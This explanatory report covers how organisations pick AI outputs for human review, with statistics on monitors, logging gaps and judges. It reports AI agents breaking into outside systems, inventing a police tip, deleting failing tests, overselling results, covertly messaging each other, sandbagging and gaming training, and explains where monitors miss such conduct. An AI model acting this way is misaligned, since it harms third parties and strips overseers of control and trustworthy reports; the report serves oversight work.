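# Deciding which AI outputs get human review when most draw no attention

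## The review problem and a running example

In human review of AI output, people read part of what an AI system produces to find what has gone wrong and act on it. Companies that build AI models do this, and so do many organisations that use them. There is often too much to read. A language model can answer questions for millions of people, and an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or visiting websites) can leave a log that takes a person ten minutes or more to follow. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that assistants often produce more answers than people can check before users see them, so any answer not selected for review reaches its user unchecked. Somebody has to decide how many answers to review and which ones, which is hard mainly because so many of the items that matter look like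 all the others.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the scale of the problem. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched for cases in which those models had got into real outside systems during security tests. An automated scan of roughly 481 million records of AI runs passed 9.2 million of them to a second automated stage. People would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read just those 9.2 million at ten minutes each. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and nothing else as serious.

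### From recorded output to action

The unit of review is an *item*, which is one thing that a person could read and judge, such as an answer, a log entry or a transcript. A *transcript* is the record of one AI run, including the actions the system took and any reasoning it wrote down. A *problem item* is one that a careful reader with enough time would judge to need action. This definition depends on human judgement, so careful readers will disagree about some borderline items.

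A review programme first records items. A *monitor* then scores or flags them. A monitor is any automated check, from a keyword search to a second language model that reads the whole transcript. A *flag* marks an item as a possible problem item, and can come from a monitor or from a person, such as a user who complains. A reader works through the queue of flagged items and decides which flags are right. Somebody then acts on the result, for example by correcting the answer, closing the account, repairing the software or warning whoever was harmed. The recorded items without a flag make up the *unflagged pool*. The *review budget* is the number of items, or hours of reading, that the human reviewers can manage in a given period.

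Programmes differ in how much happens before a person looks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor on its test environments that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The company's checks on training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, were slower, and a person ruled on each flagged environment. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have, even though the checks had caught them.

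Every item that passes a monitor ends up in one of four cells. The letters stand for the number of items in each.

| | Problem item | Harmless item |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True flag (A) | False flag (B) |
| **Not flagged** | Missed problem (C) | Rightly left alone (D) |

The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all items that are problem items, (A + C) / (A + B + C + D). *Recall* is the share of problem items that the monitor flags, A / (A + C). *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are problem items, A / (A + B). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, B / (B + D). Even a low false-positive rate can fill a queue when harmless items vastly outnumber problem items. A human reader also has a recall, which is the share of the problem items they read that they recognise as problems.

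A team that reads the items its monitor flags will learn A and B, and so its precision, through ordinary work. C, which is needed to calculate recall, stays unknown unless someone also reads items that the monitor did not flag. One partial remedy is the *planted case*, a known problem item that the organisers put in the queue to test whether anyone catches it.

### Three purposes

People read AI output to catch individual problems, to measure how common problems are, and to discourage misconduct. Each purpose calls for selecting outputs differently.

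A team that wants to catch problems should read the items with the highest *review value*, the harm that reading an item is expected to prevent per unit of reading time. These aren't always the most suspicious items. Park and colleagues describe two wrong answers. One is highly suspicious, but correcting it would mean reconstructing what an ambiguous source was about. The other is only moderately suspicious, but its error is a number that the reader can correct from the cited table. Correcting the number may be a better use of the reader's next few minutes.

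Reviewing only the most suspicious items is nearly useless for measuring how common problems are. If 60% of those items turn out to be bad, the rest of the pool could still contain hundreds of problems or none. To estimate the overall rate, the team has to pick items by chance, each with a known *inclusion probability* (the chance that it is drawn for review), and accept that most of what it reads will be fine.

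Review discourages misconduct only if nobody can predict which items will go unread, and if those who might misbehave know about the review and have something to lose from it.

Reading one output can serve more than one purpose, but the purposes compete for reviewers' limited time. A team that spends every hour on its most alarming flags may catch many problems in a year and still not know whether it caught most of the problems that existed or only 1% of them.

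### Problems that look ordinary

A *low-salience item* is one that looks ordinary at a glance, whether or not it is a problem item. Nearly all low-salience items are harmless, so the harmful ones are hard to find.

On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model was working on an automated assignment to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which concerned the homicide and included the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the tip, which opens "I may have information regarding this case" and mentions someone matching the description near a street named on the page. The wording is polite and unremarkable. The page contained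 no description of a perpetrator, but a reader would have had to compare the tip with the page to see that the model had made it up. The model broke no explicit rule, because its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, among other things, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the submission with three other kinds of unintended action and rates the real-world impact of all the cases Anthropic had found as minimal. A similar form on another site might have done more damage, and the transcript would have looked no different.

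Changes to code and records can also escape notice. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a failing set of software tests pass, and the agent deletes the test that fails. The log shows one removed file and a successful run. In case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. These were all simulations, so they show that models can do such things but not how often they do them in real use. During actual training in February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The company discarded three days of work because of this and other signs that the model was gaming its training. Few people would see a single comment of that sort as a reason to stop a training run.

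Outputs can also be simply wrong, and a reviewer can't tell a false figure in a fluent summary from a correct one without opening the source. Reading such an item quickly is little better than not reading it, so the time spent per item matters as much as the number of items reviewed.

### Why people are in the process

Even with this much output, organisations keep people in the process rather than leaving the whole job to monitors. They do so partly because monitors make mistakes that somebody has to sort out, and partly because people have to decide what "needs action" means. The company also has to answer to a police department for a false tip, since a model cannot.

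EU law will also require human oversight of some AI systems. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) summarises Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring that people oversee systems the Act classes as high-risk, and that they be able to monitor these systems' operation and detect and address anomalies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. A high-risk system already on the market before its starting date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

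Article 14 often does not cover a company's own coding agents or a general chatbot, so a company that reviews them is often doing so for its own reasons. Where the article does apply, its protection is limited. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) argues that a law can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that the person can still tell when intervention is warranted. Naito points out that oversight mandates of this type specify what reviewers must do, but not how their capacity will keep pace with what they must review.

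### When volume makes review nominal

Naito turns that last point into an argument. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reader time that one output requires at the proper depth, and C the reader time available. Real review of everything is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

When the left side is larger, reviewers either leave some outputs unread or read each one more superficially, and either way they find fewer errors. They go on approving outputs and the throughput figures look normal, but review has become *nominal*. An earlier preprint by Naito, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person in this position, a "moral crumple zone", meaning someone who takes the blame for a system without controlling it.

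For the overload to persist, Naito assumes that human reviewers or the organisation remain accountable for errors, that review capacity grows slowly, and that an open population of submitters can increase its output with little added effort or money. The argument applies only to fields where errors can do severe harm and no mechanical check can establish that an output is correct. Under these conditions, if the load V × L grows by a fraction g each year while capacity grows only linearly, load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. If load grows at 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the staff delays that point by only 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left but doesn't prevent the overload. An institution can prevent it only by stopping growth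 in the load it admits to review, or by expanding capacity at a compound rate at least as high as the load's.

The mathematics is sound and, as Naito remarks, elementary. The evidence for the premises is weaker, and Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. The best support comes from research Naito cites on patent examiners, which found that when a promotion reduces the hours they have for each application, they search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are on average less valid. This is good evidence that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time, though the examiners were reading patent applications, not agent logs.

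Whether the argument applies to a programme depends mostly on whether it takes submissions from an open population, as a public chatbot does. A company that runs its own agents has no such population and can slow down, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze all changes to the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and returned the flagged ones to use only after they were repaired.

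The argument also concerns review that is supposed to approve every item. A programme that openly reads only a small sample is not nominal in this sense, but it becomes nominal when someone presents the sample as approval of the whole. In Naito's view, having a second AI approve the items doesn't solve the problem, because a fallible checker needs checking too. The second AI does need checking, but people can do this by reading a sample of its decisions, which takes far fewer hours than reading everything it reads.

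### The running example

The running example uses invented, round figures. An organisation records 1,000,000 transcripts a month from its AI agents. Of these, 500 are problem items, a base rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, but nobody in the organisation knows how many there are. Its reviewers can do 2,000 ten-minute readings a month, which takes about 333 hours, or roughly two people working full time. They recognise a problem item 80% of the time when they read one.

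Reading everything would take about 167,000 hours a month, 500 times the hours the organisation has. Even then, the readers would miss 100 of the 500 problem items, since they recognise only four in five.

Suppose instead that the reviewers draw their 2,000 transcripts at random. Each transcript then has an inclusion probability of 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.2%, and the expected number of problem items among those they read is

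2,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 1.

The two reviewers see an average of one problem item a month and recognise 0.8. In about 45% of months they will recognise none, after 333 hours of reading. Hiring two more people would raise the average catch to 1.6, and training the original two to recognise every problem item they read would raise it to 1. Either change would still leave nearly all of the 500 problem items uncaught.

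The same hours of random review are more useful for estimating how common problem items are than for finding them. If one transcript in a hundred were a problem item, 2,000 random readings would contain about 20 of them, and the reviewers would recognise about 16. A month in which they find one or none is therefore strong evidence that the base rate is well below 1%, even though almost all of that month's problem items remain in the pool.

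## Listing everything that could be reviewed

The calculations in the running example depend on the million transcripts being a complete record of the organisation's runs. A run missing from the list has an inclusion probability of zero, and no monitor, ranking or random draw can raise it. Survey statisticians call this kind of list a *sampling frame* and its gaps *undercoverage*. Undercoverage is in one respect worse than a weak monitor, because reviewers who sample the unflagged pool will eventually find the kind of thing the monitor misses, but they will never find a run that isn't in the pool.

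### Taking the inventory

The first step is to find every way a model receives work. Customer-facing products are easy to remember, but a list can easily miss test runs, training runs, staff experiments, contractors' tools, subagents (agents that another agent starts) and anything a vendor runs on the organisation's behalf. Asking who holds a key or account that can call a model, as well as which projects exist, can uncover forgotten projects whose keys still work.

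A chatbot's record may need only the question and the answer. An agent's log needs the instructions, each action and its result, any written reasoning, the model version, the account and the time, because an agent can take a harmful action and still give a normal-looking final answer. The log should also include network traffic, since a prompt or a configuration file can be wrong about whether the machine has internet access.

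Somebody then has to decide how long to keep each kind of record. The period must be longer than the time problems take to surface, which in the 2026 cases below ranged from about two months to more than six. Each source also needs a named owner who will notice when its logs stop arriving. This matters most where two organisations share a source, because each may assume the other is checking.

Finally, the organisation compares its list with a count from another system, such as the model provider's bill, the usage meter on its own servers or the number of jobs that a scheduler started. The second count must not depend on the logging software, or a fault in that software will lower both totals and they will still match. One agent run can produce hundreds of billed requests, so both systems need to label each run with the same ID. Having more transcripts than the second count is also worth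 investigating, since it can mean duplicates or an account that somebody else pays for.

In the running example, suppose that the first comparison came out as follows (the figures are again invented).

| Source | Runs on the bill | Transcripts on the list | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agents | 620,000 | 620,000 | 0 |
| Coding agents | 240,000 | 238,000 | 2,000 |
| Test runs | 90,000 | 52,000 | 38,000 |
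| Contractors' tools | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **950,000** | **50,000** |

The list covers 95% of all transcripts but only 58% of those from test runs. If the 50,000 missing runs are typical, they contain 25 of the month's 500 problem items. If the riskiest work happens in tests, the missing runs could contain many more. Once the organisation turns on logging for these runs, its list will include all one million transcripts used in the rest of the example.

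### The incident outside the first search

Anthropic's own gap was in its test runs. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began looking for anything similar in its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day the company had found three incidents in which Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations.

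In each case the model was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional target and was told it had no internet access. The machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, and neither company knew. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The earliest of the three incidents was in April, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so the evidence had gone undetected in stored transcripts for up to three months.

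Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose quickly, Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks through the records. Staff found the missed set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator that was going to investigate the incidents. When they scanned it, they found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. This moved the start of the known problem three months earlier than Anthropic had reported in July.

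People discovered the gap in the first search by chance, when another task required gathering the same records again. A review programme can run this check deliberately by having two people compile the list from different systems and compare their results.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. The wider search covered everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, subagent logs and other records. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which can appear in a transcript even when everyone believes the machine is offline. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) that the first stage flagged. The search found the four known incidents again,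 which comprised seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million.

The search found all four again, which is encouraging, but the searchers already knew about them when they designed it. The first stage would have missed a run that did damage without leaving an address or similar trace in the transcript. The second stage relied on a model's judgement, which can fail on long transcripts. The conclusion that nothing else was as serious also does not rule out lesser cases. A month later, Anthropic published a batch of unintended actions that it considered significantly less severe, including the false police tip.

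These runs had gone unread partly because tests looked safe. Anthropic already monitored its internal coding agents and some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time. Anthropic wrote in August that for evaluations in general, "we only conducted automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact". A sample can easily miss events this rare. If it were a random 10% of runs (an invented figure), it would have a 0.9⁷, or 48%, chance of containing none of the seven. The company has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

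### Traffic whose flags nobody logged

An organisation can also hold transcripts without reviewing them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on a risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026. The chats came from about 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, on platforms that collect human feedback on the models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping build biological weapons did not work on those platforms. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flags "\[were\] not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

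On a dashboard that counts only flags, a source with 133 million exchanges and no checks looks the same as a perfectly clean one. The inventory should therefore record how many items from each source a monitor checked, as well as how many it flagged.

Because the raw transcripts still existed, Anthropic could have Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message that people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from such exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning that the information could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Ninety-two transcripts are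 too few to rule out misuse across 133 million exchanges, so the reassurance depends mostly on the model's scan.

The same platforms also carried traffic that was on no one's list. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, after this access had been available for several weeks.

### Discovery months later

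The false homicide tip reached the Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026. According to Fortune, the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and only then found it among the site's stored submissions. Anthropic's October report lists the case among actions that the company itself observed in its evaluations and internal use, so Anthropic discovered the tip itself. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites TechCrunch's reporting that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If that is right, Anthropic took most of the 81 days to discover the tip, then told the police less than three weeks later.

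Any retention period has to be longer than these delays. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 60 days, the record of the tip would have disappeared on 16 September, before the company knew to look for it. A 180-day limit would have erased the record of the January break-in before anyone found it in August.

OpenAI's search of its past agent activity has been longer and more expensive. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the July break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. This led the company to widen its search beyond break-ins to include "agent spam", its term for material that agents post on other people's websites and that somebody may have to clean up. A search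 for intrusions would miss many of these posts, so old records can become relevant when the definition of a problem item changes.

In late September OpenAI was working backward month by month from the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of the company's updates. It was notifying third parties as it went, starting with cases in which models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website. Working backward makes sense if recent models are the more capable ones, but it leaves until last the oldest records, which are due for deletion first. An organisation that starts such a search should suspend routine deletion the same day.

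Outsiders also waited a long time to learn of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian Medicare statistics portal. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) dates the intrusion to 18 June, and the prime minister spoke about it on 24 September, 98 days later. The portal held aggregate data, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with several US government websites. That same day Transluce, an outside research lab, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Records kept outside the company can thus provide another count to compare with its own list.

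### What full logging costs

Storage is seldom the main expense. If a transcript in the running example is 500 kilobytes, a month's worth is 500 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Searching old records can cost far more, at least for a large developer. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, reports that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to investigate 50 petabytes of data. These figures come from trade coverage and should be read with some caution, but even a much smaller bill would be a good reason to index records when they arrive.

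The privacy risk of keeping full logs is harder to express in money. OpenAI found 53 instances in which user-supplied images had ended up on image-hosting sites, at unlisted links, after agents in its research environment sent data to outside services. Full logs create another copy of such material that somebody has to protect. Logs of an attack can be especially sensitive. In one of the Anthropic incidents, the model extracted passwords and other credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data, all of which an accurate transcript may reproduce. EU data-protection law also requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it for their stated purpose, so it is rarely lawful to keep transcripts containing such data forever.

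A reasonable compromise is to keep a short index entry for every run and delete the full text sooner. The entry might give the run number, time, model, account, tools and web addresses contacted. A team could then do something like the first stage of Anthropic's wider search on the index, without opening anyone's conversation. Web addresses can reveal personal information, so the index also needs access limits and a deletion date. Removing names and passwords from the full text reduces the risk further, but heavy redaction can destroy evidence, such as the webpage a reader needs to check the Philadelphia tip.

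### Periods with missing records

Some records will be missing anyway, and a programme can still say something exact about the period. Let N be the number of listed items, M the number missing and p the base rate among the listed ones. The base rate for the whole period must lie between

pN / (N + M) and (pN + M) / (N + M).

The lower figure assumes that none of the missing items is a problem item, and the upper assumes that all of them are. In the first comparison, 950,000 runs were listed and 50,000 were missing. If p is 0.05%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.0475% to 5.05%. With only one record in twenty missing, the upper figure is more than a hundred times the lower, because problem items are so rare among the listed runs.

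The upper figure is a limit, not a forecast. To narrow the range, the programme has to make an assumption, which it should state. If problem items are k times as common among the missing runs as among the listed ones, the overall rate is p(N + kM) / (N + M). With k at 1, the rate stays at 0.05%, and with k at 10, it rises to 0.0725%. A high value of k is prudent when whatever stopped the logging could also have made problems more likely. On the contractors' platforms, for example, one setting removed both the safeguard and the record.

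Other evidence can help. A bill shows how many runs took place, and network logs show which outside systems the runs contacted. Those systems may have kept copies, as the Philadelphia site did. The same source's records from a later month are a weaker guide, especially if the organisation has changed models since.

The people running the programme may also have to correct what they said before they knew about the gap. Anthropic did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, in February 2026. In August the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said that finding the gap made it more likely that similar ones existed.

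## Using automated monitors to narrow the pool

The organisation in the running example finds about one problem item a month by reading 2,000 of its million transcripts at random. A monitor can improve on that by giving the readers a smaller pool in which problem items are more common. How much it helps depends on how many problem items it flags and, even more, on how many harmless items it flags.

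### How many flags are right

Let N be the number of items, b the base rate, r the monitor's recall and f its false-positive rate. The monitor flags N × b × r problem items and N × (1 − b) × f harmless ones, so

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

N cancels out, so a larger pool makes the queue longer without changing the share of flags that are right.

Most monitors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold. The organisation can therefore run the same monitor at a *broad setting*, with a low threshold, or at a *strict setting*, with a high one. Suppose the two settings perform as follows.

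| | Broad setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| True flags | 400 | 300 |
| False flags | 49,975 | about 1,000 |
| All flags | about 50,400 | about 1,300 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 23% |
| Hours to read every flag | about 8,400 | about 217 |

At the broad setting, the monitor flags 400 of the 500 problem items, but the team would need 25 months to read one month's flags. If the readers took 2,000 of those flags at random, they would see about 16 problem items and recognise 13. At the strict setting, they can read every flag, recognise 240 problem items and still have time for 700 more readings. A good reading order would raise the 13, but the strict setting starts far ahead even though it misses more problem items.

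The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that a flag is right are the odds that any item is a problem item, here 1 to 1,999, multiplied by r / f, which is 16 at the broad setting and 600 at the strict one. For half the flags to be right, r / f would have to be about 2,000, which at 60% recall means a false-positive rate of 0.03%. Better recall barely improves precision at the broad setting. A monitor that caught all 500 problem items there would still raise almost 50,000 false flags, so its precision would be under 1%.

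The strict setting leaves 200 problem items in the unflagged pool, and the broad setting leaves 100. If the extra hundred could include something catastrophic, the organisation may want a separate monitor for that type of harm, with a low threshold and reviewer time set aside for the items it flags.

### Rules

The cheapest monitor to run is a rule, such as a search for a word, a command or a web address. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts began with one. A rule can find an item that would otherwise draw no attention, if the record contains the sign and somebody thought to search for it. A rule that flags every coding transcript in which a test file disappears would find the agent that deleted a failing test, along with many legitimate clean-ups. No list of suspicious words would have found the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the tip's wording was ordinary.

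A rule that works well for one purpose can be useless for a related one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a software cache to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents began their messages with "zz", so searching for those letters narrowed the cache's roughly 20 million entries to 1.2 million. The search correctly left out the other 18.8 million, which didn't look like deliberate communication. But a random sample suggested that more than 90% of the excluded entries came from agents trying to cheat on their tasks, so someone using the same search to look for cheating would have missed most of the evidence.

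OpenAI used a similar text search to pick out 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. To check how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The board served as a second record to compare the transcripts with, as a network log might in other cases.

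Even when a rule matches exactly what its author intended, the match may not mean what its label suggests. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value 15% of the time. One of their rules credited an agent with checking the calculator if the agent repeated a calculation. Agents often replaced the wrong value with the right one without comment, and the rule recorded no check. An agent that repeated a calculation because it was stuck in a loop could get credit for checking. The rule's labels agreed poorly with those of human reviewers (kappa 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

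Adeniji and colleagues recommend storing each automated label with its evidence and a record of whether the rule's question applied to that run and whether something cut the run short. A reviewer may then need one minute instead of ten to dismiss a flag, because it points to the line that triggered it.

### Language-model judges

A language-model judge reads a transcript against written instructions and returns a verdict or a score. It can surface problems that are easy to overlook because each step looks normal and the problem lies in how the steps fit together. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which a coding agent deleted one of a set of software tests because it was failing. The agent's final summary then said the set had been converted, with a green tick beside the claim, so a person skimming the summary would have thought the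 job was finished.

A judge, like a human reader, can recognise an invention such as the Philadelphia tip only if it also receives the source. Some behaviour may leave no trace in the model's actions. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) reports that judges needed a model's written reasoning to detect *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below one's ability). The reasoning made little difference to detecting *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, because the exploit is usually visible in the code. METR adds that some sandbagging probably can't be detected from transcripts at all.

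METR built this dataset because it had begun using judges without any way to test them. The dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and confirmed that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 contained some behaviour of interest. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best judges caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs.

Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test a year later in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They kept METR's instructions to the judges almost unchanged and ran five models: GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from METR's original test, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, which refused to label the logs. A different prompt might have prevented the refusals,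 but a programme has to count any transcript its judge refuses to label as unchecked.

These detection rates are good, but they are almost the same as those of the broad setting in the running example, where fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. Hall and Thompson similarly found that the harder they pushed the judges to catch every case, the more false alarms somebody would have to sort through. They conclude that the models they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly all bad behaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is.

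The labelled transcripts also can't show whether a judge is good enough for the strict setting. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag, on average, one of METR's 1,014 confirmed harmless runs. If it flagged none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false flags a month in the running example instead of 1,000. METR has another 8,229 runs that it presumes harmless, but it expects about 6% of those labels, nearly 500, to be wrong, which is far too many for measuring a rate of 0.1%. An organisation that wants a rate this low has to measure it on its own traffic, by having people read what the monitor flags.

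The recall figures also call for caution, because recall could be lower on subtle, spontaneous cases. METR found its natural cases of reward hacking through keyword searches, surprising scores and some automated classification, so the dataset leaves out any that these methods missed. Most of the other cases, including nearly all the sandbagging, came from telling models to misbehave, and METR says these are often obvious.

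### From flags to a rate

The view that judges suit measurement better than detection is right for common behaviour and much less so for rare behaviour. If q is the share of all items that a monitor flags, then q = br + (1 − b)f, and rearranging gives an estimate of the base rate:

b = (q − f) / (r − f).

Suppose an organisation believes its monitor has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, but the true false-positive rate this month is 5.1%. If 10% of items are problem items, the formula returns 10.1%, and the error is too small to matter. If the base rate is 0.05%, as in the running example, the formula returns 0.18%, nearly four times the true rate. At that same base rate, if the true false-positive rate is 4.9%, the formula returns a negative rate.

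The best recent measurement on real work concerns fairly common behaviour. Zhang and the research lab Transluce applied judges to about 8,600 coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. They looked for *overselling*, which meant claiming more success than the transcript supported, and *monitor evasion*, which meant weakening checks or review without the user's permission. The judges also marked a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, for example sending unreviewed code to production.

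| Severe cases | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The study's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour therefore describes the public sessions, and the rate across both sources is nearer 1%. Different models handled different, non-random parts of the data, so the results can't be used to rank the models. Borrowing a base rate from another source is also risky. An organisation that used the public overselling rate to estimate the rate in traffic like Transluce's would be wrong by a factor of nearly twenty.

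At rates this low, a small error in the judge matters. The 1.9% comes to about 95 sessions, and if the judge wrongly marked just 1% of harmless sessions as severe, about half of those 95 would be mistakes. According to a copy of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* on LessWrong, the team tried to prevent this by testing the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions and rewriting them after checking the cases marked severe. They then compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand, and had a second model act as a sceptic about severe cases. The 1.9% is more credible as a minimum than as an exact rate, because the sceptical check removes false alarms but doesn't recover missed cases.

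If the base rate were 2%, or one problem item in 50 instead of one in 2,000, the broad setting would have a precision of about 25%, slightly better than the strict setting's in the running example. A vendor's claim about precision is therefore nearly meaningless without the base rate of the test data. METR warns that the share of bad runs in its dataset does not indicate how often they occur.

### Unusual activations and unusual numbers

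Someone with access to a model's internals can monitor its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tried two kinds of probe in an exercise where one team built sandbagging models and another tried to identify them. It trained one kind to separate true statements from false ones, and the other on transcripts of models instructed to sandbag. Methods that used the models' internals were significantly more promising than those that used only their outputs. But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that the probes also flagged some harmless text and failed entirely on one model.

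A probe might flag a transcript whose text is completely ordinary, which neither a rule nor a judge can do. It can't catch an honest mistake, because a model that has misread a table may show no internal sign of dishonesty. An organisation that rents its model from another company usually can't run probes at all.

An *anomaly score* measures how far an item is from the usual range of some quantity, such as running time, cost, number of websites contacted or test result. A common version subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so a run that cost four standard deviations more than the average scores 4. The same method works on activations. Anomaly scoring needs no labelled examples of misconduct, and it can find transcripts that look odd only when compared with thousands of others.

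METR found some of its reward-hacking runs by investigating anomalous scores. Unusual scores can reveal reward hacking because it tends to produce surprisingly good results. METR also searched the same runs for sandbagging and found none. There may have been none, but sandbagging is harder to detect from scores because it produces disappointing results, which are common.

An anomaly score generally finds unusual transcripts, and some of these may come from innocent customers with strange requests. Suppose the readers spend all 2,000 readings on the most unusual transcripts. If problem items are k times as common there as in the whole pool, the readers will read k of them on average, compared with one if they chose transcripts at random. With a k of 10, they would still leave 490 of the 500 problem items unread.

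Harmful behavior can also be the norm. On the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents using the unsanctioned message board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. An anomaly score calibrated on those agents would have flagged the ones that did not take part. The score has to be calibrated on a period or group that there is good reason to think is healthy.

Crude volume signals do sometimes work. A week earlier, on 4 July, agents had crashed the server behind the cache by sending it too much traffic, and the outage led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, dealt with the vulnerability that had given agents administrator access, and wiped the cache. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were again leaving one another messages. The anomaly had led people to a fault in the server, but they had not learned from it how widely the agents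 were cooperating.

### Letting one reading stand for many

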